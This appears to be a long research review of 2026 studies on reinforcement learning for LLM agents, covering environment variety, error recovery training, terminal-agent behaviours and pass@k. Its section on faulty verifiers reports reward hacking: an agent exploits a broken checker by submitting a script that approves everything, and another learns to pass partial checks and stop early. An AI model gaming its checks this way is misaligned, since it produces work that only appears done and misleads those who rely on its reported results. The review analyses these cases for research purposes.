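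*Rufus-Air* reports the before-and-after scores that DeepSeek's comparison lacks. Its general agent stage began with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, each with a database and about 35 tools. The researchers removed tasks that appeared unsolvable and those that the current model always or never solved, then trained on the remaining 2,000 or so.

During this stage, the model's score rose from 34.95 to 42.75 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of real tool servers, and from 74.00 to 83.80 on the retail part of τ²-Bench. These gains came from RL, because the model did not imitate a teacher between the measurements.

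Both benchmarks were somewhat familiar in form, so RL on synthetic servers improved a kind of work the model had already practiced. General agent data made up 40% of the examples in the earlier SFT stage and included a dataset modeled on τ²-Bench and trajectories with tool servers. The researchers give no software-repair score from before this RL stage, so their results can't show whether the benefit extended to coding agents. Scores on single-turn science and programming questions rose by 2 to 3 points.

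### One plain computer, many subjects

Researchers can also vary only the subject matter of an environment. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (January 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained models in a plain sandbox with a shell and a file editor. The tasks were questions about documents, including encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and exam material. The team stored the documents as files, often among irrelevant ones, so the agent had to find what it needed.

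They also trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on other data. Every score below comes from tests in the sandbox. The middle column shows the average score across mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following.

| Training data | Mean of six subjects (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 11.2 |
| Software repair | 26.3 | 17.4 |
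| Mathematics | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| General documents, in the prompt | 31.4 | 16.2 |
| General documents, as files | 36.1 | 12.8 |

Training on software tasks raised scores by 6.2 points on software tasks and by only 0.2 points elsewhere. This supports the skeptic's reading of V3.2-Exp more directly than DeepSeek's own comparison does, because the copies started from the same model.

But mathematics is also a single domain, and training on it raised the average over the other five subjects by 5.9 points. So the number of domains can't be the only thing that matters. Training on mathematics may carry over more easily because its problems, like most of the test questions, have short answers that a program can check.

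The results from the general documents are also hard to explain simply as learned agency. Storing the documents as files was meant to teach exploration, and it gave the best average across the six subjects. But it gave the smallest gain of the four on software repair, which requires constant file exploration. That gain was 1.6 points, or about eight tasks, which is well within what chance could produce.

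Much of the improvement came from learning to use the sandbox at all. Before training, the small model scored 46.0% in mathematics without a computer and 32.5% with one, and it wandered for an average of 23.7 turns per task. After training on the files, it needed 7.0 turns and scored 53.3% in mathematics in the sandbox. Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which could already use a computer well. Its average over the six subjects rose by 2.3 points, nearly all of it from a 12.2-point gain on long documents, the test most like its training.

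### More environments with the same amount of training

If variety itself helps, scores should keep rising as developers add training environments. Xi and colleagues' mixed training on five environments couldn't show this because the researchers held none out for testing. Dong and colleagues varied the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score across four sets of benchmark tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains slowed after 500 environments, and one web-search test accounted for half of the increase. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they held the amount of training fixed, so agents trained in more environments may also have had more training overall.

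In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) generated 64 apps with a median of 144 functions each and trained 849 models on different selections of tasks. For a given number of training tasks, they could compare training on a few apps with many tasks each to training on many apps with a few tasks each. They scored the models on four new apps from the same generator and on AppWorld, which has its own apps.

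Agents trained on 64 to 512 tasks did best when all the tasks came from 8 apps, but with 4,096 or more tasks, 64 apps were clearly better. Even 1,024 tasks per app used only about half of the tools in a typical app, so the 8-app agents still had new things to practice. The benefit of varying the data also depended on the number of examples. With small budgets, it was better to make every task new, while with more than 4,096 examples it was better to repeat each task with four different starting databases.

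Szot and colleagues summarize the results in a formula:

predicted score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, A is the number of apps, S the number of starting databases per task, D the amount of data in each database (most of it irrelevant to the task), and T the number of tasks per app. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling that depends on variety, and the second describes how close the agent gets to that ceiling with more tasks. On the largest training runs, which the researchers kept out of the fitting, the formula was off by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

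In this formula, doubling the number of apps raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the number of databases per task. If that is right, some of the benefit of variety comes from something other than meeting new tools, possibly from agents learning not to rely on details that happen to stay the same, as when Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to their environments. However, the researchers chose a formula that treats the two alike, so its good fit is only weak evidence that their effects are equal.

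The advantage of variety shrank as models grew. With 32,768 tasks in total, a more varied mixture beat a less varied one by an average of 3.9 points across three outside benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model, 2.3 for a 9-billion one and 1.4 for a 27-billion one. These models all learned by imitating a stronger model, and RL may scale differently.

Two other studies had similar results. Chen and colleagues kept the training set at 12,000 examples while widening the tools from one domain to four. Their agents did better on unfamiliar tasks than agents trained on up to 48,000 examples that used only search and browsing. *Beyond Quantity* (2026) found that, for code agents, increasing the variety of trajectories led to a higher performance ceiling than increasing their number.

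### General ability or wider coverage

A rising curve doesn't show that agents are acquiring general skills, because scores would rise even if each environment taught only local habits. With thousands of environments, a new test is more likely to resemble at least one of them. DeepSeek's invented tasks include trip planning, for instance, so booking a flight would no longer be a distant test for an agent trained on them.

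Holding out a category would help separate these explanations. Szot and colleagues' apps fall into eight categories, such as shopping, finance and fitness. They could train agents on seven categories and test them on the eighth, then add more apps from those seven while keeping the number of tasks fixed. If agents are learning general skills, performance in the eighth category should keep improving. If they are only gaining coverage, it should level off early while performance on new apps in the other seven keeps rising.

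The held-out category would still use the same kind of functions and databases, so a stricter test would also change the form of the work. Researchers could rank outside tests by their similarity to the nearest training environment and plot the gain from training against that ranking. If the gain comes from coverage, it should fall to about zero on the least similar tests, however many environments the agent trained in. If it comes from general ability, some gain should remain on those tests and grow as training becomes more varied. Existing results are mixed. Dong and colleagues' 8B agent made no progress on MCP-Mark's browser tasks, while Chen and colleagues' agent nearly matched a specialist at software repair.

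## Training agents to recover from their own failures

In ordinary training, an agent practices recovery only when it makes a mistake. Developers can instead start it in the middle of a failed attempt and reward it for finishing the task. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter model and raised its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 20.2% to 34.8%. The score also rose in unfamiliar harnesses, and the model got better at competition mathematics. It is much less certain whether this recovery skill carries over to other domains, because the gains in the closest test so far were too small to distinguish from chance.

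### What recovery involves

To recover, an agent has to notice an error, find its cause, repair whatever the error changed, and resume the original task. The repair makes this harder than correcting a written answer. A model can correct a proof by rewriting the faulty line, but an agent's mistakes alter files, databases and running programs, which stay altered until the agent fixes them.

One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task requires the agent to start a virtual machine with the program QEMU and make it reachable on port 2222. In one attempt, the first launch left behind a stopped QEMU process that still held the port. The next launch failed with a message that QEMU could not set up port forwarding. Changing the launch options could not fix this while the old process held the port.

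Many errors also stay hidden for a long time. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed attempts by six agents on desktop tasks. The median delay between an error and its first visible sign was 17 steps, and in 60% of the cases where a sign appeared, it came at the last step. By then, the agent may have built a lot of work on the mistake. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents took over either immediately after an error or a few steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Planning mistakes were much harder to recover from than misplaced clicks.

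### How often agents recover

Estimates of how often agents recover depend heavily on which errors researchers count. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,403 errors from ordinary attempts. Agents fixed 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on web tasks, usually within two or three steps.

Hu and colleagues counted only errors that had caused an attempt to fail. They restored the computer to a point up to 25 steps after the error and let the same agent continue, without telling it that anything was wrong. Even with three tries, the best result across all agents and starting points was 25.5%. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed attempts.

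Noticing an error helped only a little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it did not. Agents often noticed an error but repaired only some of the damaged data, or none of it.

Ordinary RL seems to improve recovery, at least in the training environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared it with the original model, starting both from identical states.

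| | FrozenLake (a grid game) | Multi-turn coding |
|---|---|---|
| Typical states where the trained model chose the better action | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States just after a planted error where it chose the better action | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from the error states, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from the error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model was no better than the original at a typical step, but it was clearly better after something had gone wrong, as we would expect if multi-step training teaches recovery. Its advantage shrank or reversed under tight limits on the number of turns. The tests used the same kinds of task as the training, so the recovery skill could be specific to those tasks.

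### From a failed attempt to a training task

Xie and colleagues directly trained a model to recover from failures, first by imitation and then by RL. The model never trained on the QEMU failure, which comes from a test task, but that failure has the same form as the ones in training and makes the procedure easier to follow.

- The original model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts a task inside a virtual machine. When it stops, the researchers save the state of the whole machine before running the verifier. In the QEMU case, this would include the stopped process holding port 2222.
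- If the attempt failed, they restore the machine and have a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. It sees the task and the full history and knows that the attempt failed, but gets no feedback from the hidden tests. Its instructions are to inspect what the attempt left behind, reread the requirements, diagnose the failure, and decide what to keep, repair or discard.
- The researchers keep a continuation only if it passes the verifier, has valid tool calls, obeys the task's rules, and does not keep repeating commands that fail. About 10,000 continuations passed these filters.
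- The student imitates 6,000 of them. It sees its own failed history and a short notice that nobody has reset the environment, but it trains only on what the teacher wrote, so it does not learn to repeat its mistakes.

The RL stage used the other 4,000 tasks. Each update included eight ordinary tasks and two recovery tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Whenever a group of ordinary attempts included a failure, the algorithm saved one failed attempt as a new recovery task. It used the newest failures first, so the agent mostly practiced on mistakes it was still making.

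All 16 attempts at a recovery task start from the same broken machine, which has a blocked port. If four of them free the port and finish the job, GRPO reinforces those four relative to the other 12. The attempts share everything up to the failure, so the difference in reward must come from what they did afterwards. In ordinary GRPO, an attempt that blocks the port and then frees it gets the same reward as one that never blocked it, so recovery gets no extra credit.

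Xie and colleagues had two trained models resume the QEMU attempt. The model trained with standard RL spent eight turns changing display, processor and network options. It ran a command to kill old QEMU processes, but the next launch failed with the same message. The recovery-trained model looked up what was using port 2222, found the old process, killed it, corrected an invalid processor name, and got QEMU running.

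This fixed the fault but may not have completed the task. QEMU opens port 2222 whether or not a login server is running inside the virtual machine, and the published case ends before anyone logs in.

In another case, the models started with a half-built Git server. The standard-RL model kept deleting the repository and starting over, while the recovery-trained model checked what already worked and fixed the rest. Xie and colleagues chose both cases as illustrations.

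### What recovery training added

On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 45.2% for the original model to 58.4%, a gain of 66 tasks out of 500. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the researchers also tested intermediate versions.

| Version | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Tasks solved, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.2 | 18 |
| After imitating the teacher | 25.8 | 23 |
| With standard RL | 28.0 | about 25 |
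| With recovery RL | 34.8 | 31 |

Recovery RL solved about six more tasks than standard RL, a difference of 6.8 points. The standard error is about 7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. It could also come from practice with longer histories than standard RL provides, since a recovery attempt starts after as many as 32 turns and can add 32 more. That practice might help on long tasks even if the model learned nothing about recovery.

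Xie and colleagues also measured how often the models recovered from errors. They used a judge model and manual checks to sort the errors into five types: planning, tool use, implementation, verification, and management of time and other resources. The recovery-trained model recovered more often than the standard-RL model from every type of error, but its recovery rate was 32% or lower for every type except tool use, which covers problems such as invalid commands.

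These rates are hard to compare between models because each model faced its own errors, and one model's errors may have been easier to fix. The judge's instructions also ruled out marking an error as unresolved if the agent passed the task, so a model that solves more tasks for any reason will tend to get a higher recovery rate. Zhu and colleagues avoided both problems by starting their two models from identical errors and counting final successes.

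### Other harnesses and other domains

Most harness studies lacked scores from before and after training. Xie and colleagues provide both, for the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks in four harnesses.

| Success rate (%) | Training harness | Terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.2 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
| After recovery training | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
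| Gain (points) | +14.6 | +10.1 | +6.7 | +12.4 |

The gain averages 9.7 points in the three unfamiliar harnesses, about two thirds of the gain in the training harness. This counts against the idea that the model mainly learned the quirks of one harness. The test is fairly weak, though, because the agent can run shell commands in every harness.

The researchers also tested the model on other kinds of work.

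| Success rate (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Aider Polyglot | SpreadsheetBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.7 | 73.3 | 17.3 | 37.8 |
| After recovery training | 86.7 | 93.3 | 20.4 | 48.8 |
| Gain (points) | +10.0 | +20.0 | +3.1 | +11.0 |

AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, Aider Polyglot is a set of coding problems in six programming languages, and SpreadsheetBench tests agents on editing real spreadsheets. The spreadsheet gain is a reasonable sign of transfer, but an agent can edit spreadsheets with short scripts, and file operations were the largest category in the imitation data.

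### Why the mathematics score rose

The AIME result is the most surprising, because a mathematics problem has no damaged environment to repair. The exam has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 20 percentage points means 28 correct answers instead of 22. Over both years, the model solved 54 of 60 problems instead of 45, a gain of 15 points with a standard error of about 7.

If the gain is real, it could come from better checking. In one of the published cases, an agent had to build a web page that would trigger an alert, but its test script exited without testing anything. The standard-RL model treated the lack of an error as success and submitted its page. The recovery-trained model checked further by opening the page in a browser, and found that no alert appeared. A model with that habit might also check a mathematical answer in a second way.

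Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation. The student learned from thousands of continuations by a much stronger model, and it may have picked up some of that model's reasoning along with its repairs. The same may have happened in the office-task experiment.

The test setup suggests two more possibilities. Xie and colleagues describe a single evaluation harness, which includes a shell, and mention no exception for AIME. If the model could run code, it may simply have become better at using it to calculate, much as Cheng and colleagues' small model learned to use its sandbox. RL also cut off responses at 8,192 tokens, and the tests cut them off at 16,000, so the trained model may have learned to finish within the limit on problems where the original model ran out of tokens.

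The ablations don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only Terminal-Bench 2.0. Imitation accounts for 5.6 of the 14.6 points there, so the teacher's demonstrations explain only part of the improvement on terminal tasks, but the split could be very different in mathematics. Testing the intermediate versions on AIME would help a lot. If the imitation-only model also scored about 93%, RL would not be needed to explain the gain. If standard RL matched recovery RL, practice at recovering would not be needed to explain it.

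### Planted errors and real ones

Xie and colleagues contrast their method with *TermiGen* (Zhu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which planted errors in terminal tasks performed by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each step, there was a 20% chance that Claude was made to commit a plausible mistake, such as running a command without the necessary permissions. At the next step without a planted error, Claude had to diagnose and fix the mistake. Trajectories averaged 25.5 turns, so a typical one would contain about five planted errors.

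After imitating these trajectories, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 31.3% on the original Terminal-Bench, up from 4.5%. Most of that gain did not depend on the planted errors. Trained on 800 trajectories, the model scored 25.0% when they included planted errors and 21.8% when they did not. Keeping trajectories that ended in failure raised the score from 25.0% to 31.3%. These may contain useful repairs, but they also made the training set 61% larger.

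Xie and colleagues object that planted errors may differ from the ones an agent makes itself. This is plausible because Hu and colleagues traced 57.3% of real failures to planning and perception, which are harder to imitate than a bad command. But nobody has compared the two kinds of error by training the same model on equal amounts of each. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) offers some indirect support for using real errors. Its method branches new attempts from the model's own failed tool calls during RL, and it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on multi-turn BFCL tasks from 42.75% to 46.75%.

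Hu and colleagues ran the best test of whether recovery examples teach something that successful examples do not. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on either recoveries from real failures or successful attempts at the same workflows, using the same number of tokens for each. The original model wrote many of the recoveries itself with hints, and a teacher stepped in only when it failed. The last three rows of the table show success in at least one of three attempts.

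| Measure (%) | Original model | Trained on successes | Trained on recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices an error it inherited | 19.9 | 23.6 | 35.2 |
| Completes the task after the error | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| MyPCBench, source of the training tasks, clean start | 9.2 | 13.8 | 24.5 |
| Odysseys, tasks on live websites, clean start | 24.1 | 28.4 | 34.9 |

Training on recovery examples worked better than training on successful examples on every measure, including on the Odysseys websites, which were outside the training environment. It improved the agent's ability to notice errors far more than its ability to finish a task after one. The Odysseys result is good evidence that the training was useful elsewhere, although the advantage was only 13 tasks out of 200. It doesn't show that recovery transferred, because the agent started each website task with no earlier mistakes to fix, and the researchers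 didn't measure how it handled the mistakes it made there.

### Recovery in an unfamiliar domain

The closest test of transfer is *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which Amazon researchers used RL to train Qwen3-4B on retail customer-service tasks with tools that often failed. A call might time out, return an error, or return outdated data without warning. In some tasks retrying was enough, in others the agent had to switch to a different tool, and the rest were impossible to complete.

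The table shows the gain over the original model when tools failed during testing, with rough estimates of the standard errors.

| Test with failing tools | Tasks | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New retail tasks | 402 | +6.3 | 3.0 | – |
| Airline service | 584 | +2.7 | 2.7 | 0.43 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 200 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 0.24 |

On retail tasks without failures, the score barely changed (64.3% before and 64.5% after), so the retail gain seems to come from handling failures. Scores also rose in the other two tests, but neither gain is larger than its standard error. The researchers also tested the agent in telecom service, but failures had lowered the original model's score by only 1.8 points there, which left little to recover.

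Notes about the specific tools helped more than training. An agent can learn the general habit of looking for alternatives when a tool fails, but it still has to know which alternatives exist. When the untrained model received notes on which retail tools could replace one another and which errors were usually temporary, its score with failing tools rose from 20.1% to 36.9%. In the airline test, adding notes about the airline tools increased the trained agent's gain from 2.7 points to 9.0.

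Duan and colleagues' data also suggest that recovery is fairly specific to the type of error. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that attempt, but from only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The overall rate was 52%, so recovering from one type of error did not predict recovering from another. Some types may be easier to recover from than others, and the differences appeared within single attempts, not as a result of training. Still, the pattern resembles one in the five-environment study, where the search agent habitually refined failed queries but an agent trained on household tasks did not.

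The Amazon test also leaves out undoing damage, the hardest part of recovery. When a tool returned an explicit error, the simulator had not carried out the call, so there was nothing to undo. A full test would place an agent in a domain absent from its training, start it from its own mistakes with the damage still in place, and compare it with the original model started from the same states. None of these 2026 studies did this. Xie and colleagues measured recovery only on terminal tasks, and Hu and colleagues measured it only in the collection of desktop applications used for training.

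Such a test would need no new methods, since both groups already save and restore failed attempts. A simpler start would be to run Qwen3.5-9B and its recovery-trained version on *UndoBench* (2026), which has 36 workflows in eight business domains. It places faults at different points before and after a change to outside data and scores recovery separately from the ability to do the task. The faults are not the agent's own mistakes, but some would leave it with real changes to deal with.

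## Terminal agents: what reinforcement learning changed

Recovering from errors is only one habit that RL might teach. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured a dozen such habits in agents that work through a command line. They conclude that RL mainly changes how an agent combines skills it already has. But much of their evidence is correlational, and directly rewarding one of the most promising habits did not improve the agent's scores.

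### Skills and behaviors

The researchers distinguish skills from behaviors. A skill is the ability to get a single step right, such as installing a package or writing a valid search command. A behavior is a pattern across several steps, such as inspecting files before changing them or dropping an approach that keeps failing. They hypothesize that pretraining and SFT supply the skills, while RL shapes the behaviors the agent uses to choose and combine them. If so, RL in a few domains should help in any domain where the agent already has the necessary skills.

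A task from TMax, a collection of synthetic terminal environments by Ivison, Yin and colleagues (*Tmax*, 2026), shows the difference between skills and behaviors. A small web service receives logs as CSV files. The agent has to connect it to the web server Nginx, write a script that rejects malformed files, and start everything. The skills include knowing Nginx's configuration syntax and launching a program in the background. Useful behaviors include reading the service's code before configuring anything, checking the log after a failed launch instead of launching again, and uploading one good file and one bad one before finishing. An agent could have all the skills and still fail because it never tried an upload.

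Yao and colleagues compared a Qwen3-8B agent's attempts at 589 benchmark tasks before and after RL, using GPT-5.4 to mark which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt. Skills that were rare before RL stayed rare, and skills that had tended to appear together still did (a correlation of 0.83). But which tasks drew on similar sets of skills changed a lot (a correlation of 0.27). The researchers infer that RL kept the agent's skills and reorganized their use.

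The contrast between the two correlations is probably exaggerated. The first compares skills across 589 tasks, so random variation largely averages out. The second compares tasks using one attempt at each, and an agent can easily take a different route on a second attempt without further training. Running the same model twice would show how far below 1 the second correlation falls by chance alone.

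### What predicts success

The researchers then trained two simple classifiers to predict whether the agent had solved a task from the record of its attempt. One used 12 behaviors measured by fixed rules, such as the share of commands that nearly repeated an earlier one. The other used which skills appeared in the record, along with the task's category.

They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

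| What the classifier saw | AUC before RL | AUC after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 12 behaviors | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Skills present | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |

Inspecting something just before finishing was the best single predictor of success (0.63), and repeating commands was the best predictor of failure (also 0.63). Switching to a substantially different command after an error, the measure closest to recovery, scored only 0.53.

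These figures don't show that the behaviors cause success. A hard task can make an agent both repeat itself and fail, even if the repetition does no harm. Part of the link between checking and success comes from how they are defined. An attempt that runs out of time or steps before the agent declares the task finished counts both as a failure and as lacking a final check, so checking and success would be correlated even if checking were useless.

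The comparison with skills is uneven too, because the classifier had data on whether a skill appeared but not on whether the agent used it well. An agent that writes a broken Nginx configuration counts as showing the same skill as one that writes a working configuration, so an AUC near 0.5 doesn't mean that skills matter little. The rise from 0.64 to 0.74 may also have occurred because the classifier had few successes to learn from before RL, when the agent averaged only 12.5% on the four benchmarks.

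### Rewarding one habit and penalizing another

A much better test is to change a behavior in training and see whether scores change. Yao and colleagues did this with the two strongest predictors by adjusting GRPO's advantage for individual steps. In one run, they added a bonus for checking before finishing. In another, they subtracted 0.05 from the advantage of each repetitive step, meaning one whose command and result both closely resembled those of an earlier step.

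As intended, one agent checked more and the other repeated itself less, but only the repetition penalty noticeably improved benchmark scores. The researchers conclude that checking accompanies success but does not directly cause it.

This means that in the experiments on office and coding tasks, where agents tested their work more after training and also solved more tasks, the extra testing may not have been what helped. But the bonus was for a very weak form of checking. Any command that only reads something, such as listing a folder, counted if it came within three commands of the end. An agent could earn the bonus without learning anything about its solution, so more thorough checks might still help.

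Yao and colleagues also varied the skills that agents learned before RL, using two SFT sets of about 13,600 trajectories each. The narrow set contained almost no examples of running Python or installing packages, while the other covered a wider range of work. The two agents scored about the same before RL, but after the same RL, the agent trained on the broader set scored much higher. This fits the hypothesis, since RL can't combine skills that the agent lacks.

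### Two domains or eight

In another experiment, the researchers sorted the tasks into eight domains and trained some agents on all of them and others on fewer. The smallest training set had about 800 environments and covered only debugging and system administration. The table shows the gain from RL on held-out tasks, in points, calculated from the published success rates.

| RL training | Debugging and systems | Six other domains |
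|---|---|---|
| Debugging and systems only | +16 | +17 |
| All eight domains | +21 | +22 |

The agent trained on two domains improved as much in the other six as in its own two. In those six, its gain was nearly 80% of the gain from training on all eight. The six include data processing, numerical work and security, so a prior tied to the subject matter could not explain the improvement.

A prior tied to the environment could still explain the gains in all eight domains. All the tasks came from one collection, and the agents always used the same harness. In both the Nginx task and a security task, the agent types one command at a time and has to declare when it is finished. Learning to do this efficiently would raise scores in every domain. Office-trained agents also improved on software tasks, which was a bigger change of setting, but those agents had imitated a strong coder.

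### What a faulty verifier teaches

If RL mainly shapes behaviors, the verifier matters a lot because it determines which behaviors earn a reward. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to review the instructions, setup and verifier of about 14,400 TMax environments. More than 60% had at least one fault. The most common fault, found in 40% of environments, was a verifier so weak that an agent could pass without doing the task.

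The true share may be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It found faults in 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had judged faulty and in 9 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had passed. Ivison and colleagues later ran their own audit with GPT 5.6 Sol and judged that 76.4% of their tasks had verifiers that were too weak. They then used the model to repair the faulty tasks.

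One of the faulty tasks asks the agent to replace an old program that checks whether a software version meets a requirement, such as being newer than 2.0.0. The verifier compares the replacement's answers with the old program's. But the old program is broken and approved everything the agent tried. The agent noticed this, submitted a script that approves everything, and received full reward. A correct replacement would have failed because its answers would have differed from the broken program's.

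If one attempt in a group finds this trick and the rest write honest replacements, only the trick earns a reward, and GRPO reinforces it strongly. The agent learns to find out what the verifier compares its output against and match that. This is an environment-specific prior, but it works in any environment with a similar fault.

Faults can also leave correct work unrewarded. In the Nginx task, the service accepts files only in the format that web forms use, but the verifier sends the file in a different format and requires the service to accept it. An agent that set everything up correctly got a reward of 0.

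In an early experiment with the TermiGen tasks, Yao and colleagues gave agents partial credit for passing some of the checks. An agent with narrow SFT earned increasing reward in training and did better on similar tasks, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell. It had learned a local habit of satisfying some of the checks and stopping early. An agent with broader SFT improved on the outside benchmarks under the same rewards, perhaps because it could solve more of the tasks. Partial credit had no such effect in the experiment on coding tasks, where experts wrote the tests and the agent was much stronger.

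### How much filtering helped

The researchers' training recipe, RIVER, keeps only environments that passed the audit and that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in two attempts. About 3,500 environments remained, less than 30% of the collection. The researchers trained four models on them, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and compared these with models that Ivison and colleagues had trained on the full collection. On average, the gains from RL were 106% larger with RIVER on Terminal-Bench Lite, a related but easier benchmark, and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

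Part of that difference may come from the setups, because Yao and colleagues took the other models' scores from the TMax paper and ran their own agents on different infrastructure. Ivison and colleagues warn that infrastructure can noticeably change scores, since slower installations cause more timeouts. The filter also removed very hard tasks, so verifier quality wasn't the only thing that changed.

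A smaller experiment gives a better comparison because both runs started from the same Qwen3-8B agent. RL on 3,500 randomly chosen TMax environments raised the average score from 12.5% to 17.7%. RIVER, helped by the repetition penalty, raised it to 19.4%. Random selection therefore achieved three quarters of that gain without any filtering. Most faulty verifiers probably still reward good attempts more often than bad ones.

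Ivison and colleagues' comparison of training sets also suggests that agents learn more from clean environments. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on each of 13 collections and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 20.5% before this training. Training on TerminalTraj, which had only 3% clean environments in Yao and colleagues' audit, lowered the score to 15.9%. TermiGen, with 10%, raised it slightly to 21.2%, and the repaired version of TMax raised it to 29.6%. The collections differ in many other ways, so clean environments may not explain the differences in scores.

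Most of the gain seems not to have required varied tasks. About 95% of the tasks in another collection, SWE-Smith, are software engineering, whereas TMax spreads its tasks evenly over nine domains. Training on SWE-Smith still raised the score to 27.3%, a gain three quarters as large as the one from TMax.

### Whether RL adds anything new

Yao and colleagues' finding that RL added few skills resembles a more pessimistic view, that RL only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do. The best-known evidence for that view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on math, coding and visual problems, with many attempts at each. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter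 starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 30%. But the original model would almost certainly solve each problem at least once in 128 attempts, so pass@128 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

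Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model already assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the range of problems it could solve.

This view is about where an ability comes from, not how far it transfers. Suppose a model reads the log after one in ten failed launches, and RL makes it do so after every one, in every kind of work. RL would have added no new ability, but the agent would still have gained transferable agency. The narrowing threatens transfer more directly, because an agent that has stopped using its less common approaches has fewer to try when its usual one fails.

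### Pass@k in agents

Yue and colleagues studied single answers and suggested that interaction with an environment might let RL go further. Two later studies tested agents, with different results.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small models on games displayed as text that looks unlike ordinary language. In one of them, FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. These are the success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

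| Game | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after | Pass@8 before RL | Pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3 | 25.6 | 47.3 | 34.0 |
| FrozenLake | 17.2 | 22.1 | 49.2 | 30.7 |

Both measures rose in ALFWorld and WebShop, whose descriptions are closer to ordinary text. Pass@8 fell for all four models in FrozenLake, but in Sokoban it rose for two of the four. The "new" environments in the title are new relative to pretraining. The agents were trained and tested in the same game, so the results concern learning in unfamiliar environments, not transfer to them.

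The researchers remedied the decline by giving the model the coordinates of important objects and using SFT on its own practice attempts to teach it to describe the current state and predict the next one. After RL, it reached 59.8% pass@1 and 69.5% pass@8 in Sokoban, both well above the original model's scores. The narrowing therefore seems to have come largely from RL on a model that did not understand the game. An agent in an unfamiliar workplace could have the same problem.

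Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that RL somewhat widened the range of problems an agent could solve. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with RL and another with SFT to answer questions with a search tool, using the same 200 problems for both. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts. The RL model solved 81 and the SFT model solved 73.

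The RL model could solve five questions that the original model could not, but it lost one, and a gain this small could easily be chance. The difference between the RL and SFT models is more convincing, because nine questions were solvable only by the RL model and one only by the SFT model. The improvement came mostly from better use of search results, which is closer to a behavior in Yao and colleagues' sense than to a new skill.

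### Transfer without long tasks

Researchers have also tested whether RL transfers when the tasks are mostly single questions. Their results conflict about as much as the results for agents.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models under rules that differed from those in training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the score under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT cut it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. The navigation test is more relevant to agents because it has several steps and the switch in directions resembles a change of tools.

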